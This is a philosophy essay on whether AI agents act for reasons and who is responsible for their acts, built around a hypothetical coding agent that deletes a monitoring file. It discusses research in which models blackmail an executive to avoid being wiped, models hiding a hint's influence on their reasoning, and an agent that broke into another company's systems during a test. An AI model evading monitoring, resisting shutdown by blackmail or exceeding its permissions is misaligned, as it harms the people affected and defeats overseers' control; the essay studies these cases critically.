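Anscombe illustrates practical knowledge with a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what is mistaken when a list doesn't match the purchases. If the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" for that purchase, the mistake is in his record, and he should change the word.

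Anscombe described the shopper's error with a remark from the *Magna Moralia*, a work attributed to Aristotle: "the mistake is in the performance". Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain the contrast by saying that the two lists have different "directions of fit". The shopper tries to make his purchases fit his list, while the detective tries to make his list fit the shopper's purchases.

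A shopper may also alter his list, for example by replacing butter with margarine if the shop has run out of butter. He has then changed his mind about what to buy, whereas the detective who alters his list is correcting a false record. So watching someone edit a list doesn't tell us which kind it is unless we know why they edited it.

### Which kind of list is a model's plan?

Suppose the coding agent starts by writing a plan to time the software, delete whatever slows it down, and leave the tests alone. One of its commands contains a mistake and deletes the tests as well. If the agent notices and restores them, it is using its plan as the shopper uses his list. If it rewrites the plan to say that the tests were redundant, it is using the plan more as the detective uses his, unless it has an independent reason to think they were redundant. Coding agents often use their plans in the first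 way. When a command fails, they usually correct the command and leave the plan unchanged.

There is also evidence that models contain states that guide what they write instead of recording it. *Chatting with Bots*, by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024), cites experiments in which Todd and colleagues found "function vectors". These are compact internal states that each correspond to a task, such as translating into Spanish, naming a country's capital or finding a word's opposite. Researchers can start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by altering the state directly. Williams and Bayne suggest that function vectors may play part of the role of intentions.

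Williams took this further in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, where he compared states inside models with five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list them:

- An intention has the job of making the world match it.
- It can concern the distant future.
- It can be abstract, as an intention to buy milk leaves open which shop to use.
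- It commits the person, ending deliberation and resisting second thoughts.
- It takes its place in larger plans.

Besides function vectors, Williams considered states that researchers had found by tracing how a model writes a rhyming couplet. He concluded that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

These findings concern states inside the model, whereas an investigator reads a written plan. A function vector might steer the agent's commands while its written plan describes something else. But text can guide action too, as the shopper's list does. Once written, the plan is part of the model's context, so it helps shape every later command. The plan could therefore work like the shopper's list even if the model had nothing like an intention before writing it.

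The main argument on the other side is based on how language models learn. They learn to predict text, and a good way to predict what somebody will write next is to work out what that person is trying to do. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claimed that models predicting the next word sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. These are representations of someone else's intentions, which suggests that the coding agent's plan is only a guess about what a helpful programmer would write at this point.

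But Andreas also claimed that once a model has formed these representations, they help cause the text it produces, as a writer's intentions do. Suppose the detective has worked out what the shopper wants, and the shopper twists his ankle and asks him to finish the shopping. The detective's list began as a hypothesis about the shopper's intentions. But if "butter" is on the list and the detective now buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought rather than in the list. How an agent uses a plan isn't settled by the plan having begun as a prediction.

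A more serious difficulty is whether the agent's reasons commit it to anything. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who give a reason commit themselves to accepting what follows from it, and to repairing or withdrawing it if it conflicts with something else they have said. Muhammad asks whether a chatbot that explains itself takes on these commitments or only produces prose that looks like reasons. If the coding agent gives the delay as its reason, for example, it is committed to leaving alone any monitoring that causes no delay. Even an agent that sticks to its reasons for a whole run may give different ones later, when a new instance starts without the record of that run.

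It also matters when the agent gives its reasons. If staff paste the log into a new instance and ask why the file was deleted, that instance can only interpret the record, as the detective would. The instance that deleted the file may also be interpreting the record if it writes its first explanation afterwards. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum describe a theory on which people, too, know their own acts by the same guesswork they apply to other people's, and are better at guessing about their own only because they have more information about themselves. If that is right, the shopper knows what he is doing in the same way the detective does, and Anscombe was wrong about what makes the shopper's knowledge special. Critics reply that this would make us spectators of our own actions.

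A plan that an agent writes in advance and uses to correct its later steps is enough like the shopping list in Anscombe's example for her account to apply. An explanation that the agent writes afterwards deserves much less authority. But an agent can also write a plan and never consult it, so an investigator has to find out whether the plan guided what the agent did.

### Having a reason and acting on it

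In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a reason explains an act only if it also causes it. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of his trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson held that we can explain this difference between the two pairs only by saying that the first one caused him to go.

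Some philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. They argued that a cause and its effect have to be separate, whereas wanting to signal a turn is part of what makes an arm movement a signal. Davidson replied that this argument confuses things with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate.

Opponents of the causal view have to explain what else makes the haircut Larry's reason. Löhrer and Sehon give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. They hold that these facts about what she would have done depend on her purpose and not on any cause. An investigator could accept either theory and run the same tests, including ones like those of Ward and colleagues,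 but the theories differ over what the tests measure. Davidson's theory treats the results as evidence of what caused the act.

Suppose the coding agent's stated reasoning includes both "this file slows every step" and "without this file, nobody will see my commands". On Davidson's account, the second sentence shows at most that the agent had a reason to escape oversight. The agent was escaping oversight only if that reason helped to cause the deletion. The reason may have played no part, like Larry's wish for cream soda.

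### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson himself saw that causation isn't enough. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have explained it if he had let go on purpose, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the reason causes the movement in the wrong way.

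The causal route from an agent's reasons to the intended result can also go wrong after the act. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired on purpose, and his wish for his enemy's death caused the death, but he didn't kill his enemy intentionally.

One common response to the climber case is to require that the movement be sensitive to what the agent is trying to achieve. A man who was letting go on purpose would open his hand wider if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would undo a safety latch if one held the rope to his hips. The nervous climber would do neither. Harry Frankfurt similarly proposes that an agent must guide a movement while it is happening, so how it began is not all that matters. For the pig case, a natural requirement is that events at least roughly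 follow the agent's plan. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum report that no solution has won general agreement. Davidson doubted that anyone could define intentional action in terms of its causes, and some of Anscombe's followers conclude that the attempt was a mistake.

Deviant causal chains are easy to imagine in language models, because the words a model uses in considering an act can affect its output without serving as reasons. Suppose the coding agent writes, "It would be convenient to be rid of monitor.py, but I'll leave it alone," and mentions the file several more times. Later it writes a command to delete a list of files, and it includes monitor.py only because models tend to repeat what is already in their context. An investigator who removes the sentence and runs the model again from that point may find that it no longer deletes the file. She could easily conclude that the agent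 deleted the file to get rid of the monitoring. But, as with the climber, the sentence caused the deletion without being the agent's reason for it.

She can tell the two cases apart by renaming the file after the agent writes its reasoning, then letting the run continue. An agent trying to remove the monitoring would look for the file under its new name. If the deletion was a slip, the command will probably still contain the old name and fail, and the agent will have no reason to search for the file.

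### A reason that does no work

Researchers can study Davidson's distinction experimentally by removing a stated reason from a model's reasoning and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a fictional scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a consulting firm's email. It learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe it at five that afternoon and replace it with another system. Some models threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe, and their stated reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

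For each of four openly available models, the researchers collected 20 passages of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They then took each sentence in a passage, kept everything before it, and had the model write the rest again 100 times. Another model sorted the final replies into six kinds: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance of the wipe.

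Removing a sentence once isn't enough, since a model may make the same point two lines later. So the researchers kept intervening until the point no longer came back, and counted how many attempts this took. Then they compared the replies from runs in which the point never reappeared with the replies from runs that contained the original sentence. If p<sub>i</sub> is the proportion of replies of kind i without the point, and q<sub>i</sub> the proportion with it, the sentence's effect is

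D = Σ p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of replies have the same proportions, and grows as they differ.

For sentences about self-preservation, D was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two kinds of reply and removing a sentence reduced blackmail from 53 to 50 per cent, D would be about 0.002 with natural logarithms. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, and did not reappear after one to four attempts. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would come out, had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival were rationalisations, and that the blackmail came from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it.

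They call this a null finding and do not claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Their caution is justified, because their method removes a sentence but leaves the situation unchanged. In every rerun, the model could still read the emails announcing the wipe and an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If Larry mutters "I need a haircut" on his way to the barber's and somebody stops him muttering, he will still go, and for the same reason. To find out whether the threat of being wiped was a reason for the blackmail, we would have to change the emails, for instance by cancelling the wipe but keeping the affair. The experiment does undermine the quick inference from "it wrote that it wanted to survive" to "it blackmailed him in order to survive".

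Macar and colleagues also studied the reverse case, in which something influences the model's answer but the model doesn't mention it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each one they picked a passage of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model each question without the hint and had it continue the reasoning from the passage's first sentence, then from its first two, and so on. The more of the passage the model received, the more often it gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

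No single sentence of the model's reasoning accounted for the hint's influence. With the hint, the model recalled slightly different facts and wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. Models often use that word when they begin to reconsider. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". Similarly, a juror who likes the defendant might judge each piece of testimony a little more generously. The reasons she gives for acquitting him do persuade her, but her liking for him also contributes to her decision, and she doesn't list it. An investigator who asked only whether her stated reasons had an effect would miss that influence.

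### Reading reasons from the inside

If a system can write down reasons that don't affect its actions and act on reasons it doesn't write down, it is natural to look for its reasons inside it. David Chalmers proposes a research programme for doing so in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His central challenge is to build a "thought logging" system. It would take facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it will rain or wanting the software to run faster. Chalmers also describes reason logging, which would add the system's reasons for its attitudes, and mechanism logging, which would add the internal mechanisms responsible for them. Nobody can do this kind of logging for human beings except piecemeal, mostly from behaviour.

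A thought log might contain both a wish to save time and a wish to be unobserved when the coding agent deleted the file. The investigator still would not know which wish led to the deletion. Davidson's account requires something like reason logging, extended from attitudes to actions, so that the log connects the deletion to the wish that caused it. Such a log could also help distinguish the agent from Block's look-up table, which passes every behavioural test but would presumably have no wishes to record.

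Researchers now mostly use probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from a model's internal activity as the model processes the sentence. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, researchers infer that the model represents that property. Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic about such methods because, they say, we have "perfect internal access" to language models, which we lack for people.

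Friedman and Duede are much less optimistic. They point out that a probe for truth trained on affirmative sentences failed on negative ones, so it had not found truth in general. Later work on larger models did better. But a probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting what most people believe, or what experts believe, since both usually match the truth. Researchers may also look for the wrong categories. Models trained on moves in the board game Othello have internal states that track the board, but probes give very different results depending on whether researchers look for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "yours".

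Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A lawyer may assume that her client is innocent, and reason consistently from that assumption, without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we would watch what she does when the stakes or the evidence change. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models needs the same kind of varied observation. Because its instructions seem to imply that the monitoring file is unneeded, the coding agent might likewise accept this without believing it.

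Someone who thinks that the agent's reasons fix the description still investigates its behaviour across situations but, unlike an interpretationist, treats that behaviour only as evidence about a state inside the agent. Probes and edited reruns can provide further evidence about that state.

### When a model disapproves of its own act

This view assumes that the agent has one set of reasons. Suppose one part of a model drives the deletion, while another part represents it as something the company would forbid. There may then be no answer to what "the agent's reason" was, because the model isn't a single agent with one point of view.

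The closest direct evidence is about something milder than disapproval. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines cases in which a model responds to the literal content of a message and misses the sender's purpose. Probes showed that the models often represented the purpose anyway. A language model processes text in stages called layers, and the purpose was detectable several layers before the layer where it affects the output. When the researchers strengthened the internal representation of the purpose, the model acted on it. So a model can represent something that bears on what it should do and still not act on it. The experiments don't show a model condemning what it is doing, and some of the models showed no failure to act on this particular kind of purpose.

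People also do things they disapprove of. A man who lights a cigarette while thinking he ought to stop is still smoking on purpose, and his reason is that he wants a cigarette. On Davidson's account, his disapproval is a reason against smoking that he had but didn't act on. The coding agent's representation that the company would object could likewise be a reason against deleting the file that it had but didn't act on. We could still say that it deleted the file to save time, and we might think worse of it because the objection was available to it.

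Another reply is that the representation is not the model's own disapproval. A state corresponding to "the company would forbid this" may be only information about the company, of the kind a detective might record. Friedman and Duede discuss conditions on belief, including that a belief must fit with the system's other beliefs and normally help guide what it does. If the state never affects any output, it is doubtful that the model believes even that the company would forbid the action. Some philosophers also hold that human belief is fragmented, so that a person relies on one set of beliefs at work and another at home. On that view, an investigator could ask which fragment was active when the agent issued the command.

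The comparison with the smoker is limited. He knows about his conflict, can tell us about it, and has to live with the consequences of both sides. If a model's parts share only an output, it's harder to say that one agent is torn between them. One mark of intentions that Williams considered is that they must cohere with a person's other intentions. A model that never met this requirement would not have intentions in the full sense.

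If one process produces the command and another writes the answer to "Why?", Anscombe's account faces a bigger problem than Davidson's. The answer would come from something that didn't perform the act, and the model would know its own act only by observation, as the detective knows the shopper's. Davidson can still look for the state that caused the command, but he has to show that this state was the agent's reason and not just something that happened inside it, like the climber's nervousness.

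## The view that only people act and the machine is their instrument

According to the instrument view, an AI agent is only a tool, like the bat in Davidson's example, so it makes no sense to look for the coding agent's reasons. On this view, the agent was neither reducing delay nor escaping oversight, because it wasn't trying to do anything. An engineer asked it to speed up some software, someone at the company let it delete files, and the incident should be described in terms of what these people did.

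People who hold this view can still say that the agent deleted the file. Davidson accepted that a ball can break a window, but he took this as short for saying that the ball's movement caused the breakage. "The agent deleted the file" can likewise mean that the agent's output caused the file to disappear. On this view, the sentence becomes false only when someone adds a purpose and means that the purpose was the agent's own.

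### How many beliefs it takes to have one

The best-known argument that machines lack purposes comes from Davidson, though he didn't draw so general a conclusion from it. In "Turing's Test" and a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", he asked what we would have to add to a computer before it could think. To want to win at chess, as a chess program seems to, one has to understand what winning is in any activity, and so have some idea of rules and of things people do for their own sake. A desire also competes with other desires and may fade after repeated frustration. Similarly, a computer may display that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson concluded that a computer could have one belief or desire only if it had a great many, a view philosophers call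 holism.

Strasser and Wilby explain in *The AI-Stance* how the argument extends to action. We explain why a man pours a cup of coffee by what he wants and believes. If he doesn't believe that coffee is a liquid, or has no idea what pouring is, the explanation fails and he isn't pouring coffee intentionally. Something without such a network of beliefs doesn't act for reasons, and whatever people do with it is tool use.

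The argument works well against a flight timetable but less well against a language model, which can answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' judgements fit together fairly well. A defender of the instrument view can reply that producing text about flights isn't the same as knowing about them. Davidson would partly agree, since he held that thoughts need the right history. He imagined a man who sees a dog and says "That's a dog", but who had previously met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs. The man's word "dog" means cog. On Davidson's view, if a computer has encountered neither animal and produces the sentence only because of its program, we have no reason to think it means anything by it. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this reasoning fallacious and grants only that some concepts depend on causal contact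 with their objects.

Even by Davidson's standard, the coding agent has a stronger case with files than with dogs, because it opens real files, changes them and gets the results back. Davidson saw no certain reason in principle why a computer could not "think, hope, desire, intend, and act like a person". But he added that we could understand its thoughts only if it physically resembled a person in important ways, and no program on a server does.

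Holism may also exclude too much. Strasser and Wilby point out that infants and some animals seem to cooperate with others, though they lack the rich system of beliefs that Davidson required. If having any attitudes meant having the whole system, a child would have to acquire it all at once, but children seem to develop gradually. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends the middle position that Davidson's arguments leave room for simple thoughts in animals. Lederman and Mahowald attribute intentions to rabbits, spiders and possibly fish. A coding agent might have a few simple aims, such as getting a program to run faster, without having a mind like ours.

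Another route to the instrument view is John Searle's claim that mental states are biological, like digestion, so a computer can't have them. Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be only one way of producing agency. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that a language model in the strict sense is only a function from a piece of text to probabilities for what comes next, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. An AI agent is such a system, so this point doesn't apply to it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the claim in its title. If that is right, an agent's output "I am going to delete this file" can't express an intention. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises such attempts to explain away the minds of language models, and recommends more caution about crediting them with consciousness than with beliefs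 and desires. Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent can't have aims, so the instrument view needs some other support.

### From a human goal to a machine's output

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that we can assign responsibility for AI without settling whether machines have minds. He starts from how engineers build them. Instead of writing out the steps, as in ordinary programming, a person chooses an objective, a formula that scores results, and training finds steps that score well. Hilbert compares this to giving a driver a destination instead of a route. A person always chooses the objective, even in what engineers call unsupervised learning. Most leading language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, and then to give answers that human judges rate highly, and people chose both objectives. Hilbert likens the system to an employee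 who chooses his own methods for meeting a manager's targets but is still following orders.

Hilbert distinguishes the goal, which the objective encodes, from the intention, which belongs to the person who chose and endorses that goal. Other people then add their own intentions in five layers, and he compares each layer to a part of raising a child. The last column below applies his layers to the coding agent, with some invented details.

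| Layer | What people decide | Comparison with a child | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What counts as success | The parents' choice of language and values | A developer rewards working, efficient code |
| 1. Training | Which data and corrections to use | Upbringing and schooling | The developer corrects some bad habits and misses others |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, instructions and safeguards | School rules | The company lets the agent delete files |
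| 3. Use | What to ask for | Directions from a teacher or coach | The engineer asks it to remove what isn't needed |
| 4. Duty of care | How to respond to signs of harm | Firm correction when something goes wrong | Staff notice, or fail to notice, that the copies have stopped |

On Hilbert's account, the output is a composite of all these human intentions, and the machine forms none of its own. This fits some cases very well, such as an American health-care algorithm he cites that gave Black patients worse access to extra care. Its designers wanted to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but they measured need by past spending. That choice explains the result, so we learn nothing by asking what the algorithm was trying to do.

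A language model's output is much harder to predict, so Hilbert compares the model to a die. The maker of a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the possible results and their chances. If rolling the same number five times in a row would do damage, the maker can work out that this happens on average once in 1,296 sets of five rolls and print a warning, after which more of the responsibility falls on whoever keeps rolling. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chooses the process that makes some sentences likely and others rare, but not any particular sentence. Hilbert therefore grades each person's responsibility by how specifically they intended the result, and by what they knew or should have known about the risk.

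Responsibility can also shift between the companies that build different layers of a system. In one of Hilbert's examples, a user mentions a school shooting and then asks a chatbot for a map of a particular high school and the location of local gun shops. The chatbot fails to connect the requests to the shooting because the company that built its interface had removed its memory between turns and added no safeguards. Hilbert places more of the responsibility on that company than on the developer of the underlying model.

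### Hilbert's use of Anscombe

Hilbert makes good use of Anscombe's account by asking under what description each person involved acted intentionally. The engineer intentionally asked for faster software, but he didn't intentionally order an end to the monitoring, so we judge him for the loss of monitoring by what he ought to have foreseen.

Hilbert also cites Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. He uses it to support holding people liable for a category of harm that their decisions made foreseeable, even if nobody intended the particular output. But the remark covers only the means a person chooses, and a foreseeable harm need not be one of them. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test of its hacking ability. According to Hilbert, the operator had disabled safety controls and told the agent only to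 score well, and the agent concluded that a break-in was the fastest way. The operator wanted a high score but didn't choose the break-in as a means to it. Even an operator who had foreseen the break-in might not have intended it, just as Anscombe's indifferent man at the pump didn't intend the deaths.

Hilbert doesn't need the remark, because people can be at fault for taking a serious risk even if they didn't intend the harm. But then people can be responsible for more than they intend, contrary to his title.

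### Children, dogs and grown men

Hilbert thinks the law already has a model for long chains of intention in its treatment of harm done by children and domestic animals. A mother can be responsible for an accident she didn't intend. It may be enough that she should have known her son needed glasses before he cycled to school. If she lets a 15-year-old drive, she may be responsible because she owns the car, taught him badly, gave him the keys too soon or failed to supervise him.

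This comparison supports Hilbert's account of responsibility, but it counts against the claim that the machine is only an instrument. A boy who throws a stone through a window throws it on purpose, and a dog that digs under a fence is trying to get out. We can hold the boy's father and the dog's owner responsible without denying either. Hilbert's employee also acts for his own reasons when he follows orders.

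Hilbert says that the chain of human intention would break only if a system rewrote its own objective so completely that no human input shaped its new goals. He says that no existing system can do this, and that when one model supplies the rewards for training another, the chain gets longer but stays intact. But an unbroken chain of human choices doesn't show that an act belongs to the people who started it. Parents' choices of language, values and schooling still shape what their son does at forty, so by Hilbert's standard that chain is intact too, yet they are no longer responsible for the windows he breaks, and he isn't their instrument.

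### How far the accordion stretches

One might try to close this gap in the argument with the accordion effect, which lets us describe an action in terms of its consequences. In Feinberg's example, retold in Fockner's *What is the accordion effect?* (2013), Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, startled Paul or killed him. If the coding agent is like the door, the engineer sent a request, deleted the monitoring file and ended the oversight, though he intended only to send the request.

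Vocabulary sets some limits on this stretching. Michael Bratman pointed out that Feinberg's version needs a suitable verb, and English has "kill" for causing a death but nothing similar for causing a traffic accident. On Davidson's simpler version, people cause whatever their actions cause. A more important limit appears when the causal chain passes through another person. A woman who gets her brother to move his finger hasn't moved his finger. In Davidson's example, Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. Jones didn't shoot Clifford, and Davidson left open whether we should say Jones killed him.

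We therefore can't tell how far to stretch the description of the engineer's act until we know whether the coding agent is more like the door or more like Smith. The instrument view is an answer to that question, so the accordion effect can't be evidence for it. The fact that we readily say the coding agent ended the monitoring by deleting a file doesn't settle the question either, because we also say that a storm blacked out a town by bringing down a power line. Davidson saw the effect as a sign of agency but thought the test worked only in some cases.

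Strasser and Wilby propose a category between a tool and a full agent. They argue that present machines can be expert at choosing means but can't compare or reconsider ends, which come from their designers or users. On this proposal, speeding up the software is something the engineer did with the agent's help, because that was his end, while deleting the file was the agent's contribution. Strasser and Wilby would let machine and person share responsibility, but only within the kind of task the machine was built for.

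Their distinction between means and ends is hard to apply to a vague request. The engineer asked the agent to remove whatever the software didn't need, and left it to work out what that was. By treating the monitoring as unneeded, the agent helped decide what the engineer's end was. The more a request leaves open, the less natural it is to describe everything that follows as the requester's doing.

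### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that neither the makers nor the users of some machines are responsible for what the machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The instructions for an ordinary product, even unwritten ones, transfer control from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither has control. Suppose a technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss.

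Matthias also considers a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground it has crossed. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on what it had learned since reaching Mars. His other examples include a lift that adapts to traffic in a building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Machines that learn by trial and error will make errors, so their designers have to allow errors that they can't list in advance. Matthias argues that we won't give up such machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control. He calls the result a responsibility gap.

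Matthias concludes that we must attribute the faulty behaviour to the machine itself, which contradicts the instrument view. But as Strasser and Wilby say, it seems senseless to blame or forgive an artificial system, and we have no idea how to punish one.

Most of the machines in Matthias's examples keep learning while people use them. If a coding agent's model stays fixed after release, its developer can at least test the finished product. But no developer can test it on every project it will be used on, and perhaps nobody foresaw a project whose monitoring was also its slowest part.

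### Is there really a gap?

Hilbert would say that Matthias asks for the wrong kind of control. The maker of a fair die can't predict the next roll, but that doesn't excuse selling, without a warning, a die that sometimes causes damage. Matthias considered the idea that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. He replied that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

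Matthias's reply sets too high a standard. A bus company can't guarantee that its drivers will never crash, but it knows roughly how often buses crash, and we expect it to check the brakes and limit working hours. One of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, also supports Hilbert. Its designers deliberately made missed cancers very unlikely, accepting more false alarms in return. They couldn't predict which patients would get a false alarm, but they controlled the balance between the two kinds of error, and we can ask whether they chose well.

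The reply still leaves a gap when the company took all reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, because then nobody was at fault. A defender of the instrument view can accept this and treat the case like the vehicle lost in the sandstorm. We don't need to find someone to blame for a landslide, and if machines don't act, an unforeseeable deletion is no more puzzling. It looks like a special problem only if we already think of the deletion as something somebody did.

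Other philosophers reply that Matthias's gap is several gaps. Some distinguish four, and the deletion illustrates them all. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, or nobody can explain it to the people it affected. If a public body was using the agent, citizens may be unable to call any official to account. And perhaps nobody sees it as their job to prevent the next one. These problems need different remedies. Better records would help people explain the deletion without making anyone more blameworthy. Matthias's argument about control bears mainly on blame, so it doesn't excuse a company for failing to appoint someone to watch the agent.

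People can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Matthias says that an operator who uses a machine as its maker specified "signals her acceptance" of responsibility for the consequences. He thinks this doesn't hold for learning machines, because nobody can specify what they will do. But people sometimes knowingly accept open-ended commitments, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan without knowing whether or why the friend will default. A company that knows it can't predict all of a coding agent's commands can similarly undertake to repair any damage they do, and the law can require this of companies that don't volunteer. Accepting responsibility in advance settles who must put things right but not whether anyone deserves blame, since the company may have done nothing wrong, just as a guarantor who pays hasn't defaulted on a loan.

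### Would it do so again?

Suppose the company reports, "We deployed an agent that deleted the monitoring code." This is true, and it rightly doesn't let the company shift the blame to its software. A fuller account of what people did would also suggest a repair. Someone had put the monitoring file inside the project, where the agent could delete it, and the company can move it to a computer that the agent can't reach. That would protect the file whatever the agent had been trying to do.

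But the company may also want to use the agent on another project, where it can reach a monitoring program that causes no delay. The report doesn't help the company predict whether the agent will delete that program too. Two companies could buy agents from different developers, give them the same permissions and request, and lose the same file. Both could truthfully issue the same report, even if only one of the agents would do it again.

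A defender of the instrument view can answer that tools have tendencies too. A car that pulls to the left today will do so tomorrow, and a mechanic can describe this without attributing a motive to the car. The company could likewise record that its agent tends to delete slow monitoring files. That may be enough if the agent always does the same thing. But if it keeps finding new methods, Dennett's argument for the intentional stance applies, and people can predict more from "it tries to get rid of whatever slows the software down" than from a list of past methods. Those who think the agent is only a tool would then have good reason to use that sentence when deciding where to deploy it, even if they didn't mean it literally.

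## Whether behaviour alone can decide between descriptions

A company that wants to know whether its coding agent will delete another monitoring program needs a good description of what the agent was doing the last time. Studying the agent's behaviour may not be enough to find one, because behaviour depends on what the agent wants, what it believes and how capable it is, and different combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. Someone who only sees a man walk past a cash machine can't tell whether he doesn't need money, didn't notice the machine or forgot his PIN.

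### Goals, beliefs and skill

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) gave an early mathematical treatment of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward, which scores each situation, and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell started with a policy and searched for the reward. The answer is never unique. If every situation scores zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero fits anything an agent might do. Many less trivial rewards usually fit too. To choose among them, Ng and Russell had to add preferences, such as favouring a reward under which the observed policy scores much higher than the alternatives.

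They assumed that the agent always does what is best for it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Let R be the reward, and let p be the planner, meaning whatever turns a reward into a policy, including the agent's biases and blunders. An observer sees at most the policy, π, where

π = p(R).

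Any reward will fit if we choose a suitable planner. For example, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A chess player who wants to win and plays brilliantly makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is extremely bad at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out descriptions like the second. Some absurd combinations of a goal (the reward) and a way of pursuing it (the planner) are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. More observation doesn't help either, because the result holds even if we know what the agent would do in every situation.

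Something other than behaviour therefore has to rule out the hopeless loser. Davidson's principle of charity, on which we assume that people are mostly competent and mostly right, would rule it out. An interpretationist would add that if two descriptions are both consistent with charity and pass every possible test, there is no further difference between them.

If we assume an agent has some competence, we can learn a great deal by observing it in new situations. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if an agent always chooses optimally, an experimenter who can redesign its surroundings needs only a few experiments to recover its reward as fully as theory allows. Inference is harder without that control. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derived upper and lower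 bounds on how it will act in a new environment, given its past behaviour. These bounds can leave several courses of action open.

A model's beliefs can confound even simple tests of intent, which may explain GPT-4's strange result with the recipe for C-4 in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned that paper's test into sets of questions that check whether a model's intentions are consistent, but a model can still get a consistent result if it misunderstands in the same way each time.

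### The agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent that ignored a coin and ran on to the end of the level comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues. Its failure was striking because it still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but did so to get somewhere useless. Throughout training, "trying to get the coin" and "trying to go right" had predicted the same movements, and the reward had favoured both equally.

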